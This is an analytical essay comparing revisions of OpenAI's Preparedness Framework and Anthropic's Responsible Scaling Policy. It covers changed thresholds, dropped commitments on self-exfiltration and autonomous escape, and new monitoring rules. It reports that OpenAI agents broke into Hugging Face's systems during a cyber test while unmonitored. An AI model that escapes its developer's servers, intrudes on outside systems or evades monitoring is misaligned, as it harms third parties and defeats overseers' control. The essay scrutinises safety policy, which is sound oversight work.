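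OpenAI dropped its promise to have outsiders audit its capability results and safeguards. But Version 2 does require regular third-party audits of the security controls for High models, for which the Beta relied on OpenAI's own security team. Neither the announcement nor the changelog mentions that the promise was dropped, which puts the change at level 4. The closest the changelog comes is a remark in item 6 that deeper evaluations "may include consultation with human experts".

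METR's review of the gpt-oss-120b experiments is an example of outside scrutiny under the weaker text. METR reviewed the method, which was one of the two kinds of audit that the Beta described, and its review reached the advisory group. But OpenAI set guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and the scope was intentionally narrow. A nondisclosure agreement also required METR to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval. Such a review can improve a test a great deal, but it gives the public less assurance than an audit whose terms the developer doesn't control.

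### Unknown unknowns and forecasts

One of the five key elements listed in the Beta was "seeking out unknown-unknowns", meaning dangers nobody had yet thought to list. OpenAI said it would continually run a process to identify and analyse them. The Preparedness team had to watch for new risks and argue for adding them to the framework. Unknown-unknowns had their own row in the sample Scorecard, rated Low before and after safeguards.

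Stein-Perlman was glad that OpenAI removed this, writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it "never made sense". That is hard to dispute for the Scorecard row, because nobody can measure a risk that nobody has identified. Searching for such risks made more sense, because a team can study how people misuse its models, read the research and look for patterns that don't fit any existing category. It's more likely to do so if this is part of its job.

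OpenAI kept some of this in version 2. It reviews the Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns significant new information, and it promises to review the whole framework at least once a year, a deadline that the Beta lacked. But OpenAI can add a danger to the Tracked Categories only if it can describe a causal pathway to severe harm and measure the capability behind it. An unforeseen danger can't meet either condition until someone has studied it, and version 2 no longer assigns anyone to look for such dangers. Items 1 and 3 of the changelog describe the new process for choosing categories but do not mention the old search, so this change is also at level 4.

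The change to forecasting is easy to overstate. Under the Beta, the Preparedness team had to forecast how risks would develop, research how dangerous capabilities grow with scale, and give early warnings. It reported its findings monthly to the advisory group, OpenAI's leadership and the board, though any recipient could change the schedule. OpenAI explained that some safeguards, such as tighter security, take time to build. A test showing that a model has reached High is of limited use if the protection it needs is still six months from being ready.

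In one of the Beta's scenarios, the team discovers a much better prompting technique, re-estimates its trends and projects that a model still in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The team then asks for an urgent review, the chief executive agrees with the evidence, and OpenAI halts that model's training until it has safeguards that bring the risk down to High.

If somebody made the same forecast under version 2, OpenAI would still have to act on it. A model that "is forecasted" to reach Critical requires additional safeguards during development, and OpenAI must start work on safeguards when a system appears likely to cross any threshold. But version 2 drops the duty to produce forecasts and the monthly report that carried them to the board. Stein-Perlman also thought the Beta was better on this point. In the announcement, OpenAI calls the new Capabilities Reports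 the successors of the Scorecard, but it prepares them for individual deployments. Neither summary mentions the monthly report or the forecasts, so these changes belong at level 4.

### Thresholds that moved

OpenAI lowered its threshold for Critical in cybersecurity, which made the framework stricter because a less capable model now triggers the safeguards. In the Beta, a model qualified if it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) "across all software projects" without human help. Hardly any system could literally meet that condition. Version 2 requires only that the model can do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The alternative route to Critical, planning and carrying out novel attacks on well-defended targets from a high-level goal, is unchanged. The lower threshold made it more likely that OpenAI would one day have to treat a model as Critical.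 That possibility became real in 2026, when, as Axios reported, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. OpenAI did not mention this improvement in either summary.

The biological and chemical thresholds moved mostly in the other direction. The table sets out the main differences.

| Threshold | Beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High | A model helps anyone with basic training create a threat, or enables an expert to develop a novel one | A model helps someone with a basic technical background create a known threat |
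| Critical | A model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, enables anyone at all to create a known one, or completes the full production cycle itself | A model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full production cycle of a biological threat itself |

Under the Beta, a model that could guide someone with no scientific training through making a known pathogen was rated Critical, and OpenAI could not develop it further until safeguards brought the risk down to High. Version 2 rates the same model High, so OpenAI can continue developing it but needs security controls and safeguards against misuse before releasing it. The Beta also gave a High rating to a model that could help an expert design a new but fairly weak pathogen, because OpenAI regarded a weak novel threat as a leading indicator of catastrophic ones. Under version 2,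 that ability reaches neither the High nor the Critical threshold.

OpenAI now compares the help a model gives novices with what they could do using the tools of 2021, which is a useful addition. Without a fixed baseline, a developer could compare each model with the previous year's, find only a small gain every time, and never rate one High.

These biological changes follow from definitions that OpenAI gave in item 2 of the changelog and more briefly in the announcement. High now means that a model amplifies existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means that it opens a new one. Under these definitions, helping an untrained person make a known weapon belongs under High. But OpenAI described this as defining and clarifying the levels, and only a reader who remembered the old thresholds would realize that it had moved a dangerous ability from Critical to High. That puts the change at level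 3.

OpenAI raised the Critical threshold for AI research. In the Beta, a model qualified if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power that training requires. In version 2, it must be a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or speed up progress fivefold over 2024 for several months. A model that could do the work of a competent human researcher unaided might have been Critical under the old wording but is probably only High under the new.

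Version 2 has no threshold for self-exfiltration, a model's theft of its own weights, which was another way for a model to reach Critical in the Beta. The new Research Category for autonomous replication covers surviving, replicating and resisting shutdown, but OpenAI did not mention escape from its own servers in it. OpenAI also did not explain what happened to this test in its note on splitting Model Autonomy, so its removal belongs at level 4.

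A new rule about misalignment, which here means that a model acts against its developers' intentions, fills some of the gap. Once a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI needs safeguards against misalignment before using it internally on a large scale. The Beta had only one sentence on the subject, and it applied only at Critical. Stein-Perlman thought the new treatment was much better, though still inadequate. Both summaries leave out this improvement, which is some evidence that OpenAI was not simply publicizing its stricter rules and omitting the looser ones.

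OpenAI also changed its definition of the harm the framework is meant to prevent. In the Beta, a catastrophic risk was one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals", and OpenAI said this included existential risk. Version 2 keeps the economic figure but replaces "many individuals" with thousands of people and no longer mentions existential risk. The number is clearer, but it raises the threshold for anyone who would have counted several hundred deaths as "many". OpenAI used "severe harm" throughout the announcement without defining it, and the changelog doesn't mention the new wording.

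### Promises that OpenAI may not have kept

A strong argument in OpenAI's favour is that it had apparently not been doing some of the things it stopped promising. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asserts that the company ignored the Beta's commitments on fine-tuned tests, audits and unknown unknowns, and describes the new text on third parties as "weaker but more honest".

The evidence is strongest for fine-tuning. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had run fine-tuning tests only on older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, OpenAI mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but it gave no comparable result for newer models. The report lists two evaluated checkpoints, a near-final version and the launched one. Adler had also reviewed the public reports before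 the revision and found it unclear whether OpenAI was keeping its promise. This evidence covers only what OpenAI published, and OpenAI could have run other tests privately, but it would have had good reason to report the harder tests if it had done them.

There is less evidence about the audits. Stein-Perlman's statement is blunt but gives no details, and because the Beta left the schedule to the advisory group, OpenAI could have argued that it had not yet missed an audit. There is even less evidence about the search for unknown unknowns, since an outsider would rarely see an internal search that found nothing.

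If OpenAI wasn't keeping the promises, the new text describes its practice more accurately, and the revision removed little actual testing. But even broken promises had some use. The Financial Times report was forceful partly because OpenAI had committed in writing to tests it had apparently stopped running. After April 15, skipping those tests no longer broke OpenAI's rules for models whose weights it kept private. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology raised a related worry with Goldman and Kahn, that companies might give certain risks lower priority in their guidelines just as AI systems were "inching up" on them.

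The argument from honesty also applies to the summaries. A single sentence, such as "we have not routinely tested fine-tuned versions of our newest models, and we no longer commit to doing so", would have met Adler's objection and kept the promise OpenAI and fifteen other companies made in Seoul to give reasons for changes. OpenAI would also have been admitting a lapse within days of an unflattering newspaper report, which may be why it left the sentence out, though it may simply not have noticed the omission.

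### Version 2 by level of disclosure

| Level | Change | Effect on OpenAI's duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Announcement | Removal of persuasion | Weaker |
| 1. Announcement | Competitor clause | Weaker |
| 2. Changelog or note | End of required safety drills | Weaker |
| 2. Changelog or note | New method for judging safeguards | Mixed: better question, more discretion |
| 2. Changelog or note | Split of Model Autonomy, with replication moved to research | Weaker |
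| 3. Wording that hides the effect | No general promise of tests on models fine-tuned for misuse | Weaker |
| 3. Wording that hides the effect | New biological and chemical thresholds | Mostly weaker; firmer baseline for novices |
| 4. Comparison only | No test at each doubling of effective compute | Weaker |
| 4. Comparison only | Independent audits of results at OpenAI's discretion | Weaker |
| 4. Comparison only | End of the standing search for unknown unknowns | Weaker |
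| 4. Comparison only | No duty to produce forecasts or monthly reports | Weaker |
| 4. Comparison only | Higher Critical threshold for AI research | Weaker |
| 4. Comparison only | No threshold for self-exfiltration | Weaker |
| 4. Comparison only | "Thousands of people" in the definition of severe harm | Clearer, possibly narrower |
| 4. Comparison only | Lower Critical threshold in cybersecurity | Stronger |
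| 4. Comparison only | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | Stronger |

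## OpenAI, 2026: rules for Critical models announced while the framework was being rewritten

In September 2026 Astra became the first model that OpenAI classified as Critical, in the cybersecurity category. OpenAI had lowered the threshold for that classification in April 2025 without mentioning the change in either summary. Version 2 of the framework contained very little about how to handle a Critical model, because OpenAI had expected to write those rules before it needed them. OpenAI announced the rules in a series of blog posts, and as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published a new version of the framework.

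### What version 2 required at Critical

Version 2 has several pages of example safeguards and a list of required security controls for High models. For Critical models, it instead requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical standard". This rule applies in all three tracked categories. Section 4.4 also requires extra safeguards during the development of Critical models and models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical.

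In the same section, OpenAI explained that the standard was missing because it had no Critical models yet and expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. This was a forecast, not a promise, so OpenAI broke no duty when it turned out to be wrong. But it was the only assurance readers had that proper rules for the most dangerous models would arrive in time.

The stop rule applies only until OpenAI has "specified" a standard. Version 2 doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard, or to get an outsider to agree that it is strict enough. But OpenAI couldn't write a standard and then ignore it, because another provision requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development.

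### From the first warning to the release

During a cybersecurity test earlier that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the intrusion only a week later. The intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named, but not Astra.

On August 7, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and presented its other measures as a way for development to continue safely. Axios said in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this might be the first time a leading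 developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

On August 18, OpenAI wrote, "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework". The sentence appears near the end of *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), most of which describes new safeguards and a slowdown in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI had paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

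The stronger word, "rewriting", comes from the press. Axios reported after a briefing that day that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) repeated this with a link to Axios. OpenAI may have put it that way in the briefing, but its written statement commits it only to evolving the framework, which it could do by adding one section.

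Both articles also say that most of the framework dates from 2023. That is misleading here because OpenAI lowered part of the cybersecurity threshold in April 2025, replacing "all software projects" with many hardened, critical systems.

That difference probably mattered on September 1, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Those results hardly show that it could do the same to all software. The Beta's other route to Critical, carrying out novel attacks from a high-level goal, might still have applied. But a stricter rule that OpenAI never advertised seems to have made the classification easier to reach.

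Version 2 doesn't forbid the release of a Critical model, but it requires OpenAI to judge first that the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI announced that judgment on September 1 and published Astra's system card, its safety report on the model, on September 3. The next day Fadilpašić (2026) reported the release in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, under a headline that nevertheless described OpenAI as having released the model "anyway".

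### The rule and the announcements side by side

| Subject | Version 2, April 2025 | OpenAI's posts, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Development of a Critical model | "halt further development" until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard" | Astra "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release" (September 1) |
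| Development of a model that may become Critical | Models forecast to reach Critical "require additional safeguards" | OpenAI is pausing "internal activities involving Astra that do not yet meet" stricter security controls (August 7) |
| Release | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" | "we believe Astra’s safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" (September 1) |
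| Text of the framework | "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level" | "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework" (August 18) |

OpenAI did not amend the framework before the designation. *Path to Astra* repeated version 2's two tests for Critical almost word for word, and linked "Preparedness Framework" to OpenAI's April 2025 announcement. None of the three posts mentioned the stop rule or OpenAI's earlier expectation that it would update the framework before any model reached Critical. Someone who read only *Path to Astra* would learn that a Critical model needs stronger safeguards, but not that OpenAI had once committed to stop developing such a model until it had worked out what those safeguards were.

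The four levels of disclosure don't quite fit this case, because they apply to changes in a text and OpenAI did not change the text. Still, a reader could find the difference between the rule and the announcement only by comparing the two documents.

Whether OpenAI broke the stop rule depends on when the rule begins to apply. If it applies as soon as a model has the ability, OpenAI should probably have stopped all development of Astra by early August, unless it already had a standard. Instead, it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. If the rule applies only after OpenAI has decided that a model is Critical, there may have been nothing to halt, because OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were adequate.

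The second reading fits version 2 better, since it makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. On that reading OpenAI probably complied. But for 25 days the company thought that Astra might be Critical, and during that time version 2 required extra safeguards at most. A rule meant to stop development should specify what happens while the developer is unsure, because a developer will nearly always be unsure for a time before it reaches a firm conclusion.

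The two-week pause doesn't settle the matter, although it is easy to mistake for the halt. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI connected the pause to the Hugging Face incident and wrote that it covered only "certain" frontier training. It held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It publicly described the safeguards for Critical models four days later, which would have been too late if the stop rule had required a published standard before training resumed.

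### Where OpenAI specified the Critical safeguards

The nearest thing to a Critical standard is a passage in *Path to Astra* headed "Safeguards required for critical capabilities". First, safeguards must robustly prevent malicious people from using Astra for the kinds of attack that define the threshold. Second, OpenAI wants a "very high standard for alignment" and must be able to quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes without authorization. This second requirement applies during internal development as well as after release, whereas version 2's specific rule on misalignment at High covered only large-scale internal use.

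These requirements are stricter than anything version 2 had spelled out, but they are goals without a pass mark. Under version 2, OpenAI is supposed to choose a measure for each safeguard and a level it must reach. In the post, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not give the score a Critical model needs. Readers can't tell whether Astra passed comfortably or narrowly, or whether OpenAI could release its next Critical model with a score of 85%.

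Stein-Perlman pointed out this weakness in 2025, objecting in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The September post does not resolve that objection.

The security half of the standard is in the August posts. OpenAI wrote on August 18 that it now required its strictest security for work involving Astra, and gave examples of the new requirements, but it did not publish a complete list like the one for High models in version 2. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on preparedness, but a system card describes how a developer assessed a particular model and does not commit the developer to treating the next one the same way.

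### OpenAI's reasons and the criticism

OpenAI explained its plans for the framework more openly than it had several of the changes in 2025. On August 18, it wrote that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company were growing, and that progress on upcoming models called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It wanted the new text to cover training and deployment together. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, spoke to reporters of an "incredible feeling of urgency", and Axios reported that the company stressed that the new measures were not just a reaction to Hugging Face.

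A company that has just found weaknesses in its training systems can fairly argue for fixing them before it perfects the wording of a policy. OpenAI also published its doubts about Astra within a day of reaching them instead of waiting for a firm result. But it had known since April 2025 that the Critical rules were missing, and version 2 of the framework requires a review at least once a year. OpenAI may have reviewed the text in the spring of 2026 and decided to leave it alone. In May, in a separate document about its legal duties, OpenAI still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

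Constantin drew attention to Pachocki's explanation of the Hugging Face breach, which was that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Pachocki also said that with AI "you should expect the unexpected", which Constantin found a striking remark from the person responsible for predicting what the models will do. Version 2's rule for testing during development depends on OpenAI's own forecasts, and the breach is some evidence that OpenAI underestimates its models, although it involved a lack of monitoring rather than a missed capability test.

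The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which applies the framework, in July 2026, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI broke up the team shortly before it had to make its first Critical designation and revise the framework.

Coggins and colleagues argued in 2025 that version 2 guarantees no mitigation of AI risks, and this episode partly supports them. OpenAI did delay Astra and strengthen its safeguards, at what it called great cost to its research, so a framework that guarantees little may still influence a company's behaviour. But the framework's text did not determine how long the delay lasted, how much work stopped or how good the safeguards had to be.

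### The rules that remain in separate posts

OpenAI seems to have continued without a new version of its Preparedness Framework through the autumn. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", but did not make clear whether this meant a new Preparedness Framework or another document. The announcements from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* page include an updated Model Spec but no Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still assesses models using version 2's three tracked categories and its High and Critical thresholds.

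Someone who wants to know OpenAI's rules for its most dangerous models therefore has to start with version 2 and add at least the following:

- August 7: OpenAI must monitor all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, and pause any internal work on Astra that doesn't meet the stricter security controls.
- August 18: it must monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.
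- September 1: the two requirements for models with Astra's cyber capabilities apply, and OpenAI must monitor "Astra-class" models for misalignment after release.
- September 28: OpenAI should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It presents this as an early guideline, and calls a full safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable) an aspiration.

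On November 18 it added OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of safeguards from research to release.

The rules in the posts don't match the framework's thresholds. "Sol capability" and "Astra-class" refer to products, and the August monitoring rule also covers models below Critical, since OpenAI rated Sol High. The rules are also easier to abandon than the framework's, because version 2 requires the Safety Advisory Group to review any proposed change to the framework, but not to a rule that OpenAI has only announced in a blog post. The monitoring rule's overhead, which OpenAI estimated at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, could give OpenAI a reason to drop it.

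When a new version appears, comparing it only with version 2 could be misleading. If OpenAI requires this monitoring only for Critical models, it could truthfully list that as a new requirement in a changelog, because version 2 doesn't contain it, even though OpenAI would have narrowed the rule it announced on August 18.

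## Anthropic, October 2024: the first rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy

On October 15, 2024, six months before OpenAI revised its framework, Anthropic replaced version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was about a year old, with version 2.0. The blog post *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described "a more flexible and nuanced approach". The changelog at the end of version 2.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), has eleven items and gives reasons for most of them. It plainly states several weakened duties that the blog post leaves out. But neither summary mentions that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards because of a rival, or that it no longer had a threshold for cyberattacks.

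### A longer interval and four admitted shortfalls

Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also "every 3 months" to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Version 2.0 keeps the fourfold trigger but allows six months of such gains to accumulate before requiring a test. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic left the new interval out of the blog post, so the change belongs at level 2.

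Under version 2.0, more than six months could pass between rounds of tests. If Anthropic finished a round on March 1, version 1.0 required it to finish the next by June 1. Under version 2.0, the next round is due on September 1, and Anthropic should "ideally" finish it within about a month of that date. The September 1 date isn't firm, because Anthropic promises only to check "routinely" whether a new round is due.

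Stein-Perlman objected to that word in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a comparison of the two versions on the forum LessWrong. If Anthropic checked after five and a half months, no assessment would be due yet, and the next check might come two months later. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the revision, thought the policy already required a full assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was surely the intention and invited Anthropic to write it down. The text supports the reading of Stein-Perlman, who still considered six months acceptable for now.

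On its policy page, Anthropic admitted four failures to meet the letter of version 1.0:

1. It completed its latest tests three days late.
2. It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without amending the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
3. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as chain-of-thought prompting (asking it to reason step by step) and best-of-N (keeping the best of several answers).
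4. Its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the policy's sixfold safety buffer.

The blog post covers the first three and links to the page, but it doesn't mention the buffer, which was probably the most important of the four. In version 1.0, Anthropic aimed to design tests with a warning threshold that a model would reach while it still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that narrowly missed the threshold in one test could be at most four times past it by the next, which left a factor of 1.5 for training to continue while staff ran the tests. A year later, Anthropic said it could not predict such a buffer with confidence. Version 2.0 uses "informal forecasts" instead, and the changelog states this change (level 2).

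Anthropic also played down the third shortfall in its blog post, saying that better techniques might have drawn out "slightly better model performance". The employee who replied to Stein-Perlman wrote of "significant under-elicitation", meaning that the tests had missed much of what the models could do, but added that the models were too far from the thresholds for this to matter. That may well be true, but "slightly" suggests that the tests missed less than the employee described.

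Anthropic dealt with three of the shortfalls by changing the rules. It lengthened the interval, removed the ambiguity about placeholder tasks and dropped the buffer. It promised to change its practice only for the missing techniques, by tracking the gaps systematically.

### What outside readers found

Stein-Perlman and the people who commented on the comparison identified most of the other important changes. The table quotes the old and new wording.

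| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Covers a model "which autonomously escapes during internal use" | Security against "theft, or compromise by malicious actors" | 4 |
| Autonomous replication | ASL-3 safeguards at a "50% aggregate success rate" on a set of tasks | A "checkpoint", by which Anthropic aims "to have met (or be close to meeting)" ASL-3 security | 2 |
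| Evaluations | A set procedure "if an evaluation threshold triggers" | An "affirmative case" that the threshold is "sufficiently far away" | 2 |
| Who decides | Board approval of replacement tests "before continuing training" | The chief executive and another officer "make the ultimate determination" | 3 |
| Loosening the policy | "in a situation of extreme emergency" | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival lacks them | 4 |

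One commenter also suspected that Anthropic had dropped its promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, a question that returned in 2025.

### Replication, AI research and cyberattacks

Anthropic based its original replication threshold on tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. The five examples included writing a simple worm and setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks made it an ASL-3 model.

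If a model reaches the checkpoint in version 2.0, Anthropic must run further tests, specify its safeguards for AI research in more detail and consider adding thresholds, but the checkpoint doesn't trigger ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic said all this in the changelog, and explained that it no longer thought the level of replication ability it had first considered would require ASL-3. Its blog post mentioned only "new capability thresholds", not the removal of an old one.

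Anthropic also announced a new threshold for AI research in the changelog. A model crosses it if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it produces two years of progress in one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018, the product of 4.2-fold growth from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after training. Two years of growth at that rate is about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. Stein-Perlman calculated that if computing power kept growing at the same rate, the other improvements would have to come about 2.7 times as fast as before to reach the threshold. This threshold is far more demanding than the one for replication.

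Version 2.0 has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic did not explain the change. The original ASL-3 threshold for catastrophic misuse covered any means of attack, and Anthropic named cyber threats as one of the domains it would evaluate. Anthropic also could not deploy an ASL-3 model until experts had tried and failed to get dangerous cybersecurity help from it. In version 2.0 the only misuse threshold is for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyber operations are the only entry on a list of capabilities that "require significant investigation", and Anthropic may test for them before or after deployment.

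A model that could help a small group black out a large part of a country's power grid would have been an ASL-3 model under the old definition, but would trigger no particular safeguards under the new one. Anthropic had not yet set a precise cyber threshold in 2023, so it gave up a general duty that would have been hard to enforce. Still, neither summary mentions the loss, which puts it at level 4. Stein-Perlman quoted the new wording on cyber operations but did not comment on what it had replaced.

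### From containment to security

In version 1.0, containment meant protection against the dangers of merely possessing a powerful model. Anthropic's two examples were that somebody might steal the model and that it might escape by itself. Version 2.0 uses the term "security" instead, and the new standard covers only attempts by people to gain access to the model.

Stein-Perlman pointed this out in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* and added that the old policy hadn't really addressed escape at ASL-3 either. That is true of the containment measures, which were mostly aimed at thieves because Anthropic had thought an ASL-3 model was unlikely to get past even simple security.

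However, one of the old ASL-3 deployment measures did concern the model's own behaviour. Anthropic promised to log all internal use, keep the logs for at least 30 days and monitor them for signs of trouble, including "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". Version 2.0 still calls for access controls and monitoring for internal use, but it doesn't mention watching for actions the model takes on its own initiative. In the changelog, Anthropic described its ASL-3 requirements as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". The new deployment standard's required outcome is resistance to misuse, which doesn't cover a model acting on its own. This change belongs at level 3.

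Version 2.0 included two plans for later models. Anthropic expected to refine the framework for AI systems that try to subvert their operators' goals, and to require a strong case about misaligned goals at the AI research threshold.

Version 2.0 also weakened the required protection against governments. Under version 1.0, ASL-3 security had to ensure that states could not steal the weights "without significant expense". Among state-sponsored programmes, version 2.0 covers only those that use broad, untargeted methods and excludes those that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic called this a clarification of "which actors are in and out of scope", which obscures that targeted state attacks had been partly in scope before. Stein-Perlman later judged that the ASL-3 security standard had not become weaker, which seems too generous on this point.

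In the same changelog item, Anthropic plainly disclosed that it had dropped a commitment affecting its existing models. At ASL-2, it no longer promised to protect against distillation by outsiders who query a model on a large scale.

### Whether the old policy was more precise

The broadest criticism came from a staff member of SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. A commenter copied the remarks into the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The critic said that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and measures with vague descriptions, and was in effect asking the public to trust it. The critic had expected the policy to become more specific as risk management matured, and worried that Anthropic could now change its criteria as it went along.

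The critic's main example was the replication threshold, with its 50% success rate. An argument between Stein-Perlman and the Anthropic employee shows that this number was less precise than it looked. Stein-Perlman had accused Anthropic of misdescribing the threshold in its test report on the model Claude 3 Opus by calling it a "yellow line", an early warning set below the real limit. The employee replied that this was only a difference in terminology.

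Another commenter then checked the policy. The main text of version 1.0 defines the threshold by "the tasks listed" in an appendix, but Anthropic calls the five tasks there "examples" and "placeholders" that would almost certainly change. The commenter concluded that the threshold was a 50% success rate on that general kind of task, and that Anthropic hadn't clearly changed its policy. Stein-Perlman withdrew the accusation and corrected it elsewhere.

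The commenter still criticized the test because five tasks make a poor early warning. If the tasks were a random sample, a model able to pass 60% of all such tasks would pass two or fewer of the five about a third of the time, and so fail to trigger the warning.

SaferAI's criticism is therefore partly right. Anthropic did remove numbers, including the 50% rate, the sixfold buffer and a rule that defined a model's abilities by what it could do after extra training worth up to 1% of its original training cost. But the old thresholds were less exact than SaferAI implied. SaferAI also compared the replication threshold with the new AI research threshold, although the checkpoint is the replication threshold's real successor.

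One part of the new method is stricter. Version 1.0 required Anthropic to respond if a test triggered a warning. Version 2.0 requires it to act as though a model has crossed the threshold unless it can show that the model is "sufficiently far" below it, even if test results are inconclusive. The weakness is that the policy doesn't specify how far is sufficient.

Stein-Perlman at first called the new ASL-3 security standard too vague as well. The old standard listed specific controls, such as a limit on queries for each set of credentials. The new one calls for threat models, recognized security frameworks and audit plans, and Anthropic expects 5–10% of its employees to work on security under it. In May, Anthropic had already put that share at around 8%. After another commenter argued that the new text was clearer about whom Anthropic had to defend against, Stein-Perlman accepted that committing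 to particular measures too early would waste resources. Stein-Perlman added that strong versions of the new approach would need outside auditors.

### Who makes the decision

Version 1.0 didn't name anyone to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, but it restricted what executives could do once a test indicated that one had. Anthropic then had to pause training and analyse the risk, unless the next level's containment measures were ready. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it had to write new tests and amend the policy, with the board's approval, before training could resume.

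Under version 2.0, staff write a report arguing that the model is far enough below the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the argument succeeds. Before deployment, they must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, but they don't need the consent of either. The announcement named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, as the new Responsible Scaling Officer.

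In the changelog, Anthropic said that having the board approve tests in advance was impractical, and that the new reports would help "decision makers". It didn't say who the decision makers were, so the change belongs at level 3.

The same two executives may also approve interim measures when ASL-3 safeguards aren't ready. These must give the same level of assurance, but version 2.0 sets no deadline for replacing them.

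Stein-Perlman wanted strong outside audits as a check on these decisions. An Anthropic employee replied that no third party could perform one at the time, and called the idea "a fabricated option". Someone from METR disagreed, writing that METR's capacity was limited but that the companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger constraint. Version 2.0 does add a third-party review about once a year, but it covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its judgments were sound.

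Another change weakened Anthropic's commitment to prepare for a pause in training. In 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances" to support a pause. In version 2.0, it promised to prepare procedures for a pause and to "set expectations with internal stakeholders", but did not mention finances. Neither summary mentions the change, so it belongs at level 4.

### Lowering safeguards because of a rival

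The basic procedure for amending the policy hardly changed. The board still had to approve amendments after consulting the Trust, though the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would now propose them. The important change is in footnote 18.

In version 1.0, Anthropic could "envisage a substantial loosening" if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless scaling, and AI would help defend against it. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and make its case in public as far as possible. Footnote 18 of the rewrite requires only that another developer has passed a capability threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangers the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards because its contribution to the total risk would be small. It would have to acknowledge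 the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate, but would not have to consult any government first.

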